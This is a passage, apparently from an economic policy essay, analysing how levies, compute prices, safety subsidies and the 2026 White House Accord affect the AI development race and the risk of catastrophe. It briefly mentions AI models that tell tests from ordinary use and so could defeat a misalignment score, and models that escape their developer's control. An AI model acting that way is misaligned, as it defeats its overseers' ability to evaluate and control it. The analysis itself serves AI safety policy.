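The method fails if the danger is below about 12 percent. Developers would then put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize, so no value of κ fits the assumed speed. The method also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of the danger at 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure the model needs.

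Gan's model assumes that developers can't change their safety share, although real ones might respond to a levy by cutting safety research as well. It also assumes that they keep the same research share from beginning to end, so it can't test a levy that applies mainly to the late stages. Such a levy might achieve much of the benefit at a lower cost, because at full speed three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

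### Holding back alone

A cautious developer could slow down without a levy, but its rivals would slow down by less. In Gan's baseline, if one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the same limit applies to all three. If one developer cuts its research only to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so. Acting alone then achieves a slightly larger share of the joint reduction, 30 percent.

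How rivals respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on the size of the prize. In the baseline they keep the same speed, but they would speed up if the prize were smaller. Charging only some firms has the same problem.

A joint promise to slow down would not hold in the model either, because each developer could still gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but not to any limit on speed, and it sets no penalties. Under such an accord, developers in the model would race as before.

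The model's one alternative to a levy or a limit is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would choose to slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret, which brings back part of the race.

### When firms stop on their own

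*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can permanently stop developing stronger technology at any time. The danger comes only from development, so when both firms stop, they keep their profits and face no further risk. If its rival also stops, a firm prefers to stop once the risk that further progress would end all profits is at least as large as the percentage by which that progress would raise its own profits.

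One of their examples shows how competition can delay the point at which firms stop. Progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30 percent per unit because the technology is better, and a further 50 percent because the firm pulls ahead of its equal rival. The danger starts at 20 percent per unit and grows. The firms may continue until it reaches 80 percent, though stopping at 30 percent would maximize their joint profits. A levy that removed the 50 percent gain from pulling ahead would bring the stopping point back to 30 percent, and would serve the same purpose as the large part of Gan's levy that offsets the prize.

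Firms can therefore limit the race without government help, but they do so late, and only if each quickly learns that the other has stopped. If they learn this too slowly, then in one possible equilibrium neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In the paper's main example, a firm takes two units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. By the paper's formulas, if each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Above about 17 percent, a firm can benefit from stopping first, and at 50 percent the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. Only extreme distrust makes disaster certain in this example, but the time units and profit rates are invented, and the example assumes a danger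 so high that both firms would be better off stopping at once.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that firms can also change speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and a firm can pause until safety catches up before continuing. The firms race if the danger to them is low and keep pace with safety if it is high. In a middle range, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A modest levy might achieve the most in this range, since it may only need to move the firms from the racing equilibrium to the other.

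The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so the danger to everyone else may be large even when the danger to firms is low. A levy is most clearly needed then, and it has to reflect the harm to third parties.

### Developers who disagree about the danger

Everyone in Gan's model agrees on how dangerous AI is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the government. The developer can first sell its product to a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and later release it to everyone or withdraw it.

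Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would earn the developer $10 billion. The government expects it to cause $15 billion of harm, while the developer expects $3 billion. If the developer has to pay for the harm after it happens, it expects to pay $3 billion and goes ahead. A $15 billion charge in advance would stop the release. An advance charge also works better when the harm could exceed what the developer owns.

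But an advance charge is hard to set correctly at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it overvalues the test and wants to involve too many people. The right charge therefore depends on how optimistic the developer is, and the government can't find that out by asking, because a developer could lower its charge by pretending to be more worried. A single rate for all developers leads some to test on too many people and others on too few.

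Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the government limit the number of people in the test, then approve or reject the product based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even though the government never learns what the developer believes.

The argument against taxes applies only to a tax with a constant rate per user. The paper shows that a tax that takes all revenue from a developer that departs from the right test size works as well as the limit. The argument also assumes that the government's view of the danger is correct. If developers know more than the government, mostly agree with it and can pay for the harm they cause, the paper favours charging them after the harm occurs.

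Disagreement about the danger would affect the levy differently in Gan's race, where a moderate levy leaves the least worried developer in the lead. A developer that sees no danger at all gains about 2.75 percent of its stake from each month it saves. The full levy of 2.7 percent removes nearly all of that gain, so a slightly higher levy would restrain even this developer. With half the levy, it still gains about 1.4 percent a month and races at full speed, while a developer that shares the government's view of the danger slows down.

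### What could the government tax?

The levy in the formula applies to the months a developer gains, which nobody can measure until the race is over. A government would have to tax something it can measure earlier.

**Research compute** comes closest to what matters in Gan's model, but a given amount of research saves much more time when a developer does little research overall. The table converts the levy using Gan's formula for arrival dates and a stake of $1 trillion.

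| Current research share | Time saved by another 0.1 percentage points of compute | Matching charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 months | $0.3 billion |
| 10% | 0.07 months | $1.9 billion |
| 1% | 0.8 months | $21 billion |

A flat charge that is right for a developer at 50 percent would be about 70 times too low for one at 1 percent. If the charge followed the table instead, the most restrained developers would pay the most per chip, which would be hard to explain and even harder to enact. The government would also have to distinguish capability research from other uses of the same chips.

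**All computing power** is easier to measure than the share used for research, because no one has to decide what counts as research. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions from AI, and on the number of calculations each company performs. But these taxes give a developer no reason to shift its existing chips away from capability research, so they slow the race only if developers buy or use fewer chips overall. A carbon tax might not reduce chip use, because a developer could switch to cleaner electricity.

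**Sales to users** are easier still to tax. The economists Korinek and Lockwood propose a "token tax" on the pieces of text that AI companies generate and sell. This could raise revenue, but it would make serving customers less profitable relative to research, so a developer might move chips from customers to research, the opposite of what a levy on speed should achieve. Where the tax falls matters a great deal in the AI race because the dangerous activity is research, not sales. In an ordinary market, it makes little difference whether a government taxes the seller or the buyer, since either tax raises what buyers pay and reduces how much they buy.

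**Profits** are a poor base if every developer pays the same percentage. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, such a tax doesn't change developers' choices, because it cuts a developer's gain from speed and its potential loss in a catastrophe by the same proportion. A tax on the winner's extra profits would work better. If the government took two thirds of the prize in Gan's baseline, the prize would fall to a quarter of the industry's value. Racing developers would then put 8.4 percent of compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. The government would not need to measure speed, but developers would have to believe years in advance that a future government would collect the tax from what may be the most powerful company in the world.

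**Danger** itself would be the ideal base. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes a tax equal to a system's revenue multiplied by a misalignment score from 0 to 1, which measures how far the system departs from what people want. A developer would owe $2 billion on a system with revenue of $20 billion and a score of 0.1, and would lose all the revenue from a completely misaligned one. The incentive is attractive, but it depends on a score that developers can't manipulate, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. The developer would also owe nothing on a dangerous model that it uses only internally, because that model has no revenue.

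Any charge on released products would miss internal use. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* argues that the longer new capabilities stay hidden before release, the harder it is for firms to hold back, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a levy set too low leaves part of the harm unpriced. In Gan's race, that part could be large. If a head start matters twice as much as the government believes, developers facing a levy of 2.7 percent still demand a V of nearly 7.8 percent before they accept another month, close to the 8.3 percent in the baseline without a levy.

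A direct limit on each developer's research share avoids this error because the government doesn't need to know how attractive the prize is. The government still has to decide how much delay the danger justifies and check what developers do with their chips. A limit also holds back a developer that could safely go faster, whereas a levy lets that developer pay and proceed. The limit is safer if going slightly too fast could cause a catastrophe, but the levy wastes less if the danger is moderate and the usefulness of research varies greatly between developers.

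## Does paying for safety research reduce danger or let developers move faster?

Safety research makes it less dangerous to develop AI at any given speed. A developer can keep its speed and benefit from the lower danger, or speed up and lose some of that benefit. Two recent models lead to opposite predictions. In Gan's race model, developers respond to better safety by racing harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh, faster safety progress makes it easier for developers to hold back.

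### Spending part of the gain on speed

Gan first raises the fixed 5 percent safety share for all three developers, as if a government had paid for the extra work and made sure it happened. The developers respond by moving compute from serving customers to capability research.

| Safety share | Capability research share | Probability of catastrophe if research stays at 50% | Probability of catastrophe after developers respond |
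|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% |

Gan reports the research shares and the figures in the last column. The third column shows what the model's formulas give if developers don't speed up. With safety at 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 29 percentage points if developers didn't speed up, but the faster race offsets about 8 of those points. Developers might offset more if they could, but at that point the two kinds of research use all of their compute, leaving none for customers.

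The extra safety research would be expensive. A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.2 billion, while safety research seems to have used roughly $390 million. In the model, five times the compute makes developers learn about safety only 62 percent faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

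Extra safety research leads developers to speed up because it makes waiting less useful. In the baseline, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Extra research leaves less danger for that month to remove, so the benefit of delay falls slightly below this threshold. The developers then go faster until the danger has risen enough that another month of delay would again remove 8.3 points. The benefit of delay rises only slowly with speed in this range, so even a small drop leads to a much faster race.

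Gan's second experiment keeps the safety share at 5 percent but makes safety research more productive. A 25 percent increase in productivity would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to their old speed. But they raise capability research to 61 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Doubling productivity would lower the probability to 32 percent at the old speed, but lowers it only to 44 percent after developers speed up. Across the improvements that Gan tests, the speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in probability.

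The effect reverses if safety research starts out less productive. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, developers learn so little by waiting that they put 95 percent of compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 89 percent. Raising productivity to the baseline would lower that probability to 81 percent if developers kept the same share of compute in capability research. But they would also have more reason to wait, so they would cut that share to 50 percent, and the probability would fall to 75 percent. Whether a subsidy speeds developers up or slows them down therefore depends on how productive safety research already is, which nobody has measured.

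The model may overstate the speed-up because it omits the revenue developers would lose by taking compute away from customers. Developers use that revenue to buy their next chips.

### When safety progress makes restraint easier

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can speed up or slow down development at any time. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. The firms face a risk of disaster only when at least one firm's technology is ahead of safety, and a disaster would end all profits for both.

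Racing means both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety does. If they are slightly ahead of safety, they pause until it catches up.

The simplest version assumes that the danger, λ, is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Safety's speed is g, as a fraction of full speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Two firms that race instead of pacing gain extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) each, in exchange for the danger λ. If the rival races regardless, a firm that holds back gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. The results are:

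- **racing only** if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β)
- **pacing only** if λ is above (1 − g)α
- **either one** if λ is between these values

The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, which are the paper's illustrative values, and a danger of 0.3 per unit of time.

| Safety's speed | Racing only if danger is below | Pacing only if danger is above | Equilibrium at a danger of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full speed | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
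| 80% of full speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 90% of full speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress helps because it narrows the gap between the safe speed and full speed, so a firm gives up less by holding back. Firms that keep to the safe speed move faster as safety research improves, but the danger remains zero because they still don't exceed that speed.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader waits for its rival to catch up, hoping that both will then pace. If the rival races anyway, the leader earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A subsidy that leaves firms in this range may change nothing unless each firm also comes to expect the other to pace. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, several other AI leaders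 voiced support, and such statements might help firms expect this of each other.

Even in this model, faster safety progress doesn't always stop the race. If the danger grows gradually as the firms get further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed. If safety starts far behind, the leader loses more by waiting for it than it gains, so it races forever. With the numbers in the table and the paper's discount rate, raising safety's speed from 80 to 90 percent more than doubles how far ahead of safety two firms level with each other can be and still pause. That distance is small in both cases, so a subsidy has a better chance of changing behaviour if it comes early.

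### Hidden capabilities

Firms can keep their newest models secret until release, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm sees what its rival has developed. In the middle range, a firm keeps pacing because its rival would start racing too if it discovered that the firm had begun to race. A long delay weakens that threat.

If the danger is low, firms don't pace even with a very short delay, while if it is high, they can pace however long the delay is. In the middle range, they can pace only up to a maximum delay, which depends on the speed of safety progress. With a danger of 0.3, the paper's formula gives a maximum of 0.10 units of time when safety moves at 75 percent of full speed, 0.31 at 80 percent and 0.94 at 84 percent. The units don't correspond to months or years, but the figures show that with a small increase in safety's speed, firms can pace despite much more secrecy.

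The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because racing also remains an equilibrium if there is any delay.

### Why the predictions differ

The two models differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh assume a completely safe speed exists. In Gan's race, safety knowledge reduces the danger but never removes it, so no developer can make itself completely safe by slowing down. Gan's developers also choose their research share only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. A firm that can respond can threaten to race if its rival does, and that threat can keep both from racing.

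The kind of safety research also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress has an effect similar to the one in Gan's race: it leaves racing firms less far ahead of safety, which makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive. But it also means firms lose less by holding back, and in the model this outweighs the added appeal of racing. Research that only reduces the danger for firms already ahead of safety does not reduce what firms lose by holding back.

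Suppose safety moves at 80 percent of full speed, and firms that move faster than safety face a danger of 0.45. The firms keep pace with safety, and nobody faces any danger. Better emergency shutdown systems then reduce the danger of going faster to 0.15. Racing is now the only equilibrium, so the danger firms face rises from zero to 0.15. If the firms had already been racing, the same improvement would have made everyone safer.

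Subsidizing methods that make the next, stronger model safe to build is more likely to encourage restraint than subsidizing ways to limit the damage from models that nobody fully understands. Many projects do some of both, so a government could not cleanly separate the two kinds of work.

Neither paper tests its prediction on real developers. Gan's partial offset seems the safer assumption for now, because pacing requires firms to know how far safety has advanced. Reliable tests are scarce, so two firms may disagree about whether they are still safe. In Gan's experiments, most of the safety gain remains even after the offset.

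### When public money replaces private money

Both models take the amount of safety research as given, so they can't show a developer accepting a subsidy and then cutting its own safety budget. Economists use "additionality" to mean the share of subsidised research that a developer would not have done without the subsidy.

Suppose a developer plans to spend $400 million on safety research and the government gives it another $100 million for it. If the developer now spends $500 million on safety, additionality is 100 percent. If it still spends $400 million and moves $100 million of its own money to capability research, additionality is zero, and the government has in effect paid for capability research. The developer's accounts would still show that it spent the whole grant on safety research.

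Gan's formulas suggest that a subsidy reduces danger if more than about a tenth of the money pays for safety research that developers wouldn't otherwise do, or about an eighth if developers also respond by racing harder. If every developer moves one percent of its compute from serving customers to safety research and doesn't otherwise change its speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72.8 percent. If that compute goes to capability research instead, the probability rises to about 75.2 percent.

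That threshold is low only because safety research is very effective in the model's baseline. Danger only starts to fall at that point, so if a tenth of the research is additional, the government pays $10 for every extra dollar of safety research and gets almost no reduction in danger. The funding is good value only if a much larger share of the research is additional.

A subsidy to one company can also lead another to spend less on safety. In Tsoy's model, client firms do less safety training because their provider does more. Developers that can copy a subsidised rival's published methods could likewise cut their own safety work. A government would miss this if it checked only the budget of the company it paid.

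### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

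Finding faults in models has the same double use. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, analyse its models during training for both debugging and alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Debugging can make a model both safer and a better product, so it would be hard to say how much of this work a safety subsidy should cover.

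The effect of the capability gain depends on how much time it saves. In Gan's baseline, devoting one more percent of compute to safety research lowers cumulative hazard by about 8.6 percentage points. If all developers arrive a month earlier, the hazard rises by about 8.3 points, so safety research that also saves everyone a month loses nearly all of its benefit.

A month is a large saving for a side effect, though, since developers that spend the same one percent of compute directly on capability research save only 0.11 months. To save a month, safety research would have to advance capabilities about nine times as effectively as research meant for that purpose. Most projects won't come close, but a single idea that speeds up all later work might.

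In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the conditions for racing and pacing depend on the gap between the firms' top speed and the speed of safety. The formulas imply that a project that adds equally to both speeds leaves those conditions unchanged. If it adds more to the top speed, racing becomes more likely.

The capability gain also encourages adoption, because developers readily use a safety method that improves their products. But they have good reason to fund such a method themselves, so a subsidy for it would probably add little research. Public money is likely to add more if it goes to methods with little commercial value, though it may then take a legal requirement or a charge to get developers to use the results.

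### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia are the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves their speed unrestricted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
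2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The news site Axios summed up the Accord's approach as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

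The Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, but it could reduce danger by leading companies to do more or better safety research. Developers would then race faster, which would offset part of that reduction, as in the two experiments. The Accord's text suggests that governments might later turn its four layers into law, which would make the controls binding but still let each developer choose its own speed. Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits and controls work, so they could prevent some accidents that the model leaves out.

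Controls that stop a model from hacking outside systems are valuable if developers are racing anyway. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they could also weaken a reason for restraint by making it less dangerous for development to outpace safety.

The audits could encourage restraint if they showed rivals what each company had developed but not yet released. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that one of them, the research organisation METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says these assessments support its commitments under the Accord and that reports will follow.

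But the evaluators' job is to assess safety, and the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results. A rival might therefore learn that OpenAI's controls work without learning how far ahead its newest model is. The Accord also doesn't create a common auditor or require a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies' reports may be hard to compare. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House's AI task force has since met the six companies and set a deadline for an external auditor.

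The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In the range where both racing and pacing are possible, these meetings could help each company expect restraint from the others. They could also raise antitrust concerns, although Gan argues that regulators should distinguish standards for safety and speed from agreements on prices or output.

If the government now subsidised the audits, it would mostly pay for work that the six companies have already promised to do. The money would probably add more if it funded research beyond the four layers, such as alignment methods that every developer can use. A limit on speed would then keep developers from losing part of the safety gain by moving faster. In Gan's model, if safety research rises to 25 percent of compute, holding capability research at its old level of 50 percent prevents the 8-point loss from the faster race.

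## Does it matter which developer is supported or charged?

Extra safety research at every developer changes how fast they all race. Supporting one developer, or charging its rivals a levy, also changes who is likely to win. That affects how much each developer spends on safety, so a government can make a disaster more likely even when its choice of developer looks sensible. Jensen and colleagues study this with a race model in which each developer can face a different price for compute.

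### A race in which developers buy compute

Each developer chooses how much compute to put into performance (x) and how much to put into safety (y). Its performance p and its safety s are then

p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute, so a value of 0.5 means four times the compute doubles the result. The last parameter, θ, is the safety-performance trade-off, which measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to keep safe. If θ is 2 and α is 0.5, a developer that doubles its performance needs 16 times as much safety compute to stay equally safe.

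Safety is expressed as odds. A developer with s = 4 has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance, of not causing a disaster. Two such developers both avoid one 64 percent of the time. The developer's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

Here σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning (its share of total performance), d is what it loses in a disaster, and r is the price of compute. The prize is worth 1.

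In a second version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose that a cautious developer has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and a careless one has a 60 percent chance. If both can cause a disaster, the chance that neither does is 57 percent, whoever wins. If only the winner can, and the cautious developer wins 70 percent of the time, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 84.5 percent. The right version depends on the kind of accident. A model that escapes during testing is dangerous even if its developer is losing the race, while harm from mass use comes mostly from whichever developer has the most users.

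The model is too complicated for general proofs, so Jensen and colleagues solved it on a computer for many parameter values and checked that each of their claims held. The model also has only one input, compute, and developers cannot enter or leave the race.

### A higher price for everyone

When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and θ is 2. If a developer halves both kinds of compute, the loss of safety compute divides its odds of staying safe by 1.41. But its performance also falls, which makes the system easier to keep safe and doubles those odds, so overall they rise by a factor of 1.41. If two developers each start with odds of 4 to 1, their odds rise to about 5.7 to 1, and the chance of a disaster falls from 36 to 28 percent.

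When θ is 0, lower performance brings no safety benefit. The same cut then reduces the odds to about 2.8 to 1 and raises the chance of a disaster to 45 percent. A levy on computing power would make AI more dangerous in that case.

Real developers would not cut both kinds of compute equally. Solving the paper's equations for one set of illustrative numbers shows how they would respond. In this example, there are two identical developers, θ is 2, compute costs 1 per unit, and a disaster costs each developer a tenth of the prize. Each developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, so the overall chance of a disaster is 19 percent. Each policy in the table applies to both developers.

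| Policy | Performance compute | Safety compute | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no change | no change | 19.0% |
| All compute at half price | +70% | +120% | 21.4% |
| Only safety compute at half price | +15% | +79% | 16.7% |
| All compute at double price | −42% | −55% | 16.7% |

A general compute subsidy raises the danger even though safety compute more than doubles, because performance grows too. A targeted subsidy lowers the danger. As in Gan's race, the developers use part of the gain to go faster, but only a small part.

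Doubling the price of all compute is as safe here as halving the price of safety compute, but it leaves developers with far less capable systems. The two are equally safe because θ is exactly twice α/β. If the trade-off were stronger, doubling the price of all compute would be safer.

Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues suggest it may be low for self-driving cars, since customers are unlikely to buy one that is capable but unsafe. They also cite research in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew. That research covered ordinary chatbots, so it is weak evidence about systems that could escape their developer's control.

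### A discount for one developer

A government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer a large enough discount on compute, as long as a disaster harms developers beyond the loss of the prize. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely. In the next table, only one of the two developers from the example gets a discount, which covers all its compute.

| Discount | Favoured developer's chance of winning | Cost to the government, relative to the prize | Chance of disaster |
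|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 19.0% |
| 50% | 56% | 0.07 | 20.0% |
| 90% | 67% | 0.5 | 20.5% |
| 99% | 78% | 3.7 | 18.6% |
| 99.9% | 85% | 27 | 15.7% |

A moderate discount leads the favoured developer to buy more compute for both performance and safety, but performance outpaces safety, as it does when compute gets cheaper for everyone. The rival is less likely to win, so it has less reason to spend on safety to protect the prize. With a huge discount, extra performance barely improves the favoured developer's chance of winning, so it puts almost all its additional compute into safety. At 99.9 percent off, it uses about 23 times as much compute for safety as for performance.

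In this example, the government would have to spend several times the value of the prize before the policy made anyone safer. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, including that the favoured developer can buy as many chips as it likes without driving up their price. Jensen and colleagues add that the result holds only if the prize is fixed. If better systems are worth more even without a rival, the favoured developer has a reason to keep improving performance after it has effectively won.

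*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

A discount on safety compute alone avoids most of the problem. If one developer in the example pays half price for its safety compute only, the chance of a disaster falls from 19 to 17.9 percent, and the subsidy costs about 2 percent of the prize. The rival's odds fall only from 9 to 8.9. The favoured developer's chance of winning is still only 51 percent, so the subsidy hardly changes the race. But if the developer can pass off performance work as safety work, the subsidy becomes more like the general discount.

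### Cheaper for one or dearer for the others

A discount for one developer and a levy on its rival can put the two in nearly the same relative position. Suppose compute costs 1 per unit. If the government halves the favoured developer's price, that developer pays 0.5 and its rival pays 1. If the government instead doubles the rival's price with a levy, they pay 1 and 2. The rival pays twice as much in both cases.

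The levy is equivalent to the subsidy combined with a doubling of the price every developer pays for compute. The subsidy increases the total compute that developers buy, and the levy reduces it.

The paper's equations imply that the levy is safer if θ is greater than α/β, the same condition as before. If θ is less than α/β, the subsidy is safer, because the extra compute improves safety faster than it adds danger. If θ equals α/β, the two policies are equally safe, because the general price level then has no effect on safety.

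This comparison is between a levy and a subsidy for all compute. A subsidy for safety compute doesn't make performance cheaper for the favoured developer, so a levy on the rival cannot reproduce its effect. The levy makes the rival's safety research more expensive, and it encourages the favoured developer to do safety research only by improving that developer's chance of winning.

The model measures only the danger, so it leaves out what users lose from the levy and what taxpayers pay for the subsidy. It also cannot show what happens if the levy drives a rival out of business, because it requires every developer to stay in the race.

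### The leader or the laggard

A government that can afford only a modest discount on compute usually does better by giving it to the developer that is already ahead. In this part of the model, the leader gets more performance from the same compute.

When the safety-performance trade-off is strong, close competition makes both developers neglect safety. A discount for the leader widens the gap and eases some of the pressure on the leader. A discount for the laggard narrows the gap and still leaves the laggard with a strong reason to neglect safety. If the leader in the running example is twice as productive as its rival, the chance of a disaster is about 23 percent without a subsidy. Halving the leader's compute price leaves that chance about the same, while halving the laggard's raises it to about 25 percent.

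So supporting the leader may be better only because it does less damage. Jensen and colleagues find that when the trade-off is strong enough, it is safest to give no one a discount.

A discount for the laggard is safer instead when the trade-off is weak and either developer can cause a disaster. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and a discount for the leader mainly pushes the laggard to take risks to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, supporting the leader is better unless θ is below −1, which would mean that greater capability makes a system much easier to keep safe.

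A government would also have to know which developer is ahead, and public rankings leave out unreleased models. A government that means to ease the race can instead intensify it by mistakenly supporting a developer that is behind.

### The more cautious developer

In the model, supporting the developer that cares most about safety can backfire, depending on what makes that developer cautious.

Jensen and colleagues first treat caution as a belief that safety is hard to achieve. A cautious developer thinks A is low, so it expects to need a lot of safety compute, while a careless one thinks A is high. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the careless developer believes safety is almost free, it is better to support the cautious one. A careless winner would do almost nothing to prevent a disaster, so the careless developer's chance of winning matters most.

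If the two developers' beliefs are closer together, supporting the less cautious one can be safer. When it falls behind, it cuts safety spending sooner than the cautious developer would, and by a larger share. Government support for the cautious developer therefore puts pressure on the rival that is more likely to respond by cutting safety.

The paper also considers a developer that is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. Supporting the other developer is again safer under many parameter values, but the difference can be very small. Suppose that, in the running example, one developer's loss from a disaster equals a fifth of the prize and the other's equals a tenth. The chance of a disaster is 18.3 percent without a subsidy, 19.2 percent if the cautious developer gets half-price compute, and 19.1 percent if the other one does. Choosing the wrong developer matters much less here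 than subsidising all of its compute.

If every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in their beliefs doesn't settle which one to support or charge. Helping the cautious developer win does not remove the danger from a careless one that loses, and may make the loser more careless.

These results apply to developers that value safety only because they would lose the prize, or worse, in a disaster. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake would behave differently, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic presents itself as that kind of company, but a government can't easily verify a company's motives, and the promise of a subsidy would encourage every developer to claim the same motives.

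### How many developers are racing

The number of developers also affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but more firms share them, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

All firms race when there are more of them than the model's critical number, even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. As an invented example, suppose that a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI safely, that every firm loses 300 if any firm causes a catastrophe, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent when many firms race.

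- The winner expects 70 − 90 = −20.
- Each loser expects −90.

All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if someone is going to build it, winning is 70 better than losing, so each firm races. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper, saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race.

A worse catastrophe would not change this. If every firm lost 3,000 in it, the winner would expect −830 and a loser −900, still a difference of 70. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result, in which the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision about when to deploy. The loss cancels exactly in the numerical example because the danger is the same whoever wins. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer can lower the danger by spending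 more on safety, so the size of its loss does affect its choices.

With fewer firms, each puts more of its resources into safety. If that cut the chance of a catastrophe to 15 percent, the winner's expected payoff in the first example would be 85 − 45 = 40. Reaching AGI would then be worth something to the winner, as it is when the number of firms is below the critical number.

When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it is also less likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives, because firms use enough of the extra resources for safety. With more firms than that, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A general subsidy can therefore help in a market with few firms and do harm in a crowded one, while a levy that shrinks every firm's resources does the reverse.

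In the model, resources are money or compute that a firm can use however it likes. A subsidy tied to safety research might still help in a crowded market if firms could not shift their own money from safety to speed.

It is hard to tell which side of the critical number today's industry is on. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. These remarks don't settle the question, because executives might make them whether their firms expected to lose from reaching AGI or expected to gain but wanted to do so more safely.

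Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The order matters because supporting a crowded field first may add to the danger until some firms leave. A levy on a favoured developer's rivals could reduce the number of firms, but until those rivals leave, it takes money they might have spent on safety.

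### A cautious public competitor

A government could instead build its own AI project, with instructions to put safety ahead of speed. According to the Harris School's account, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

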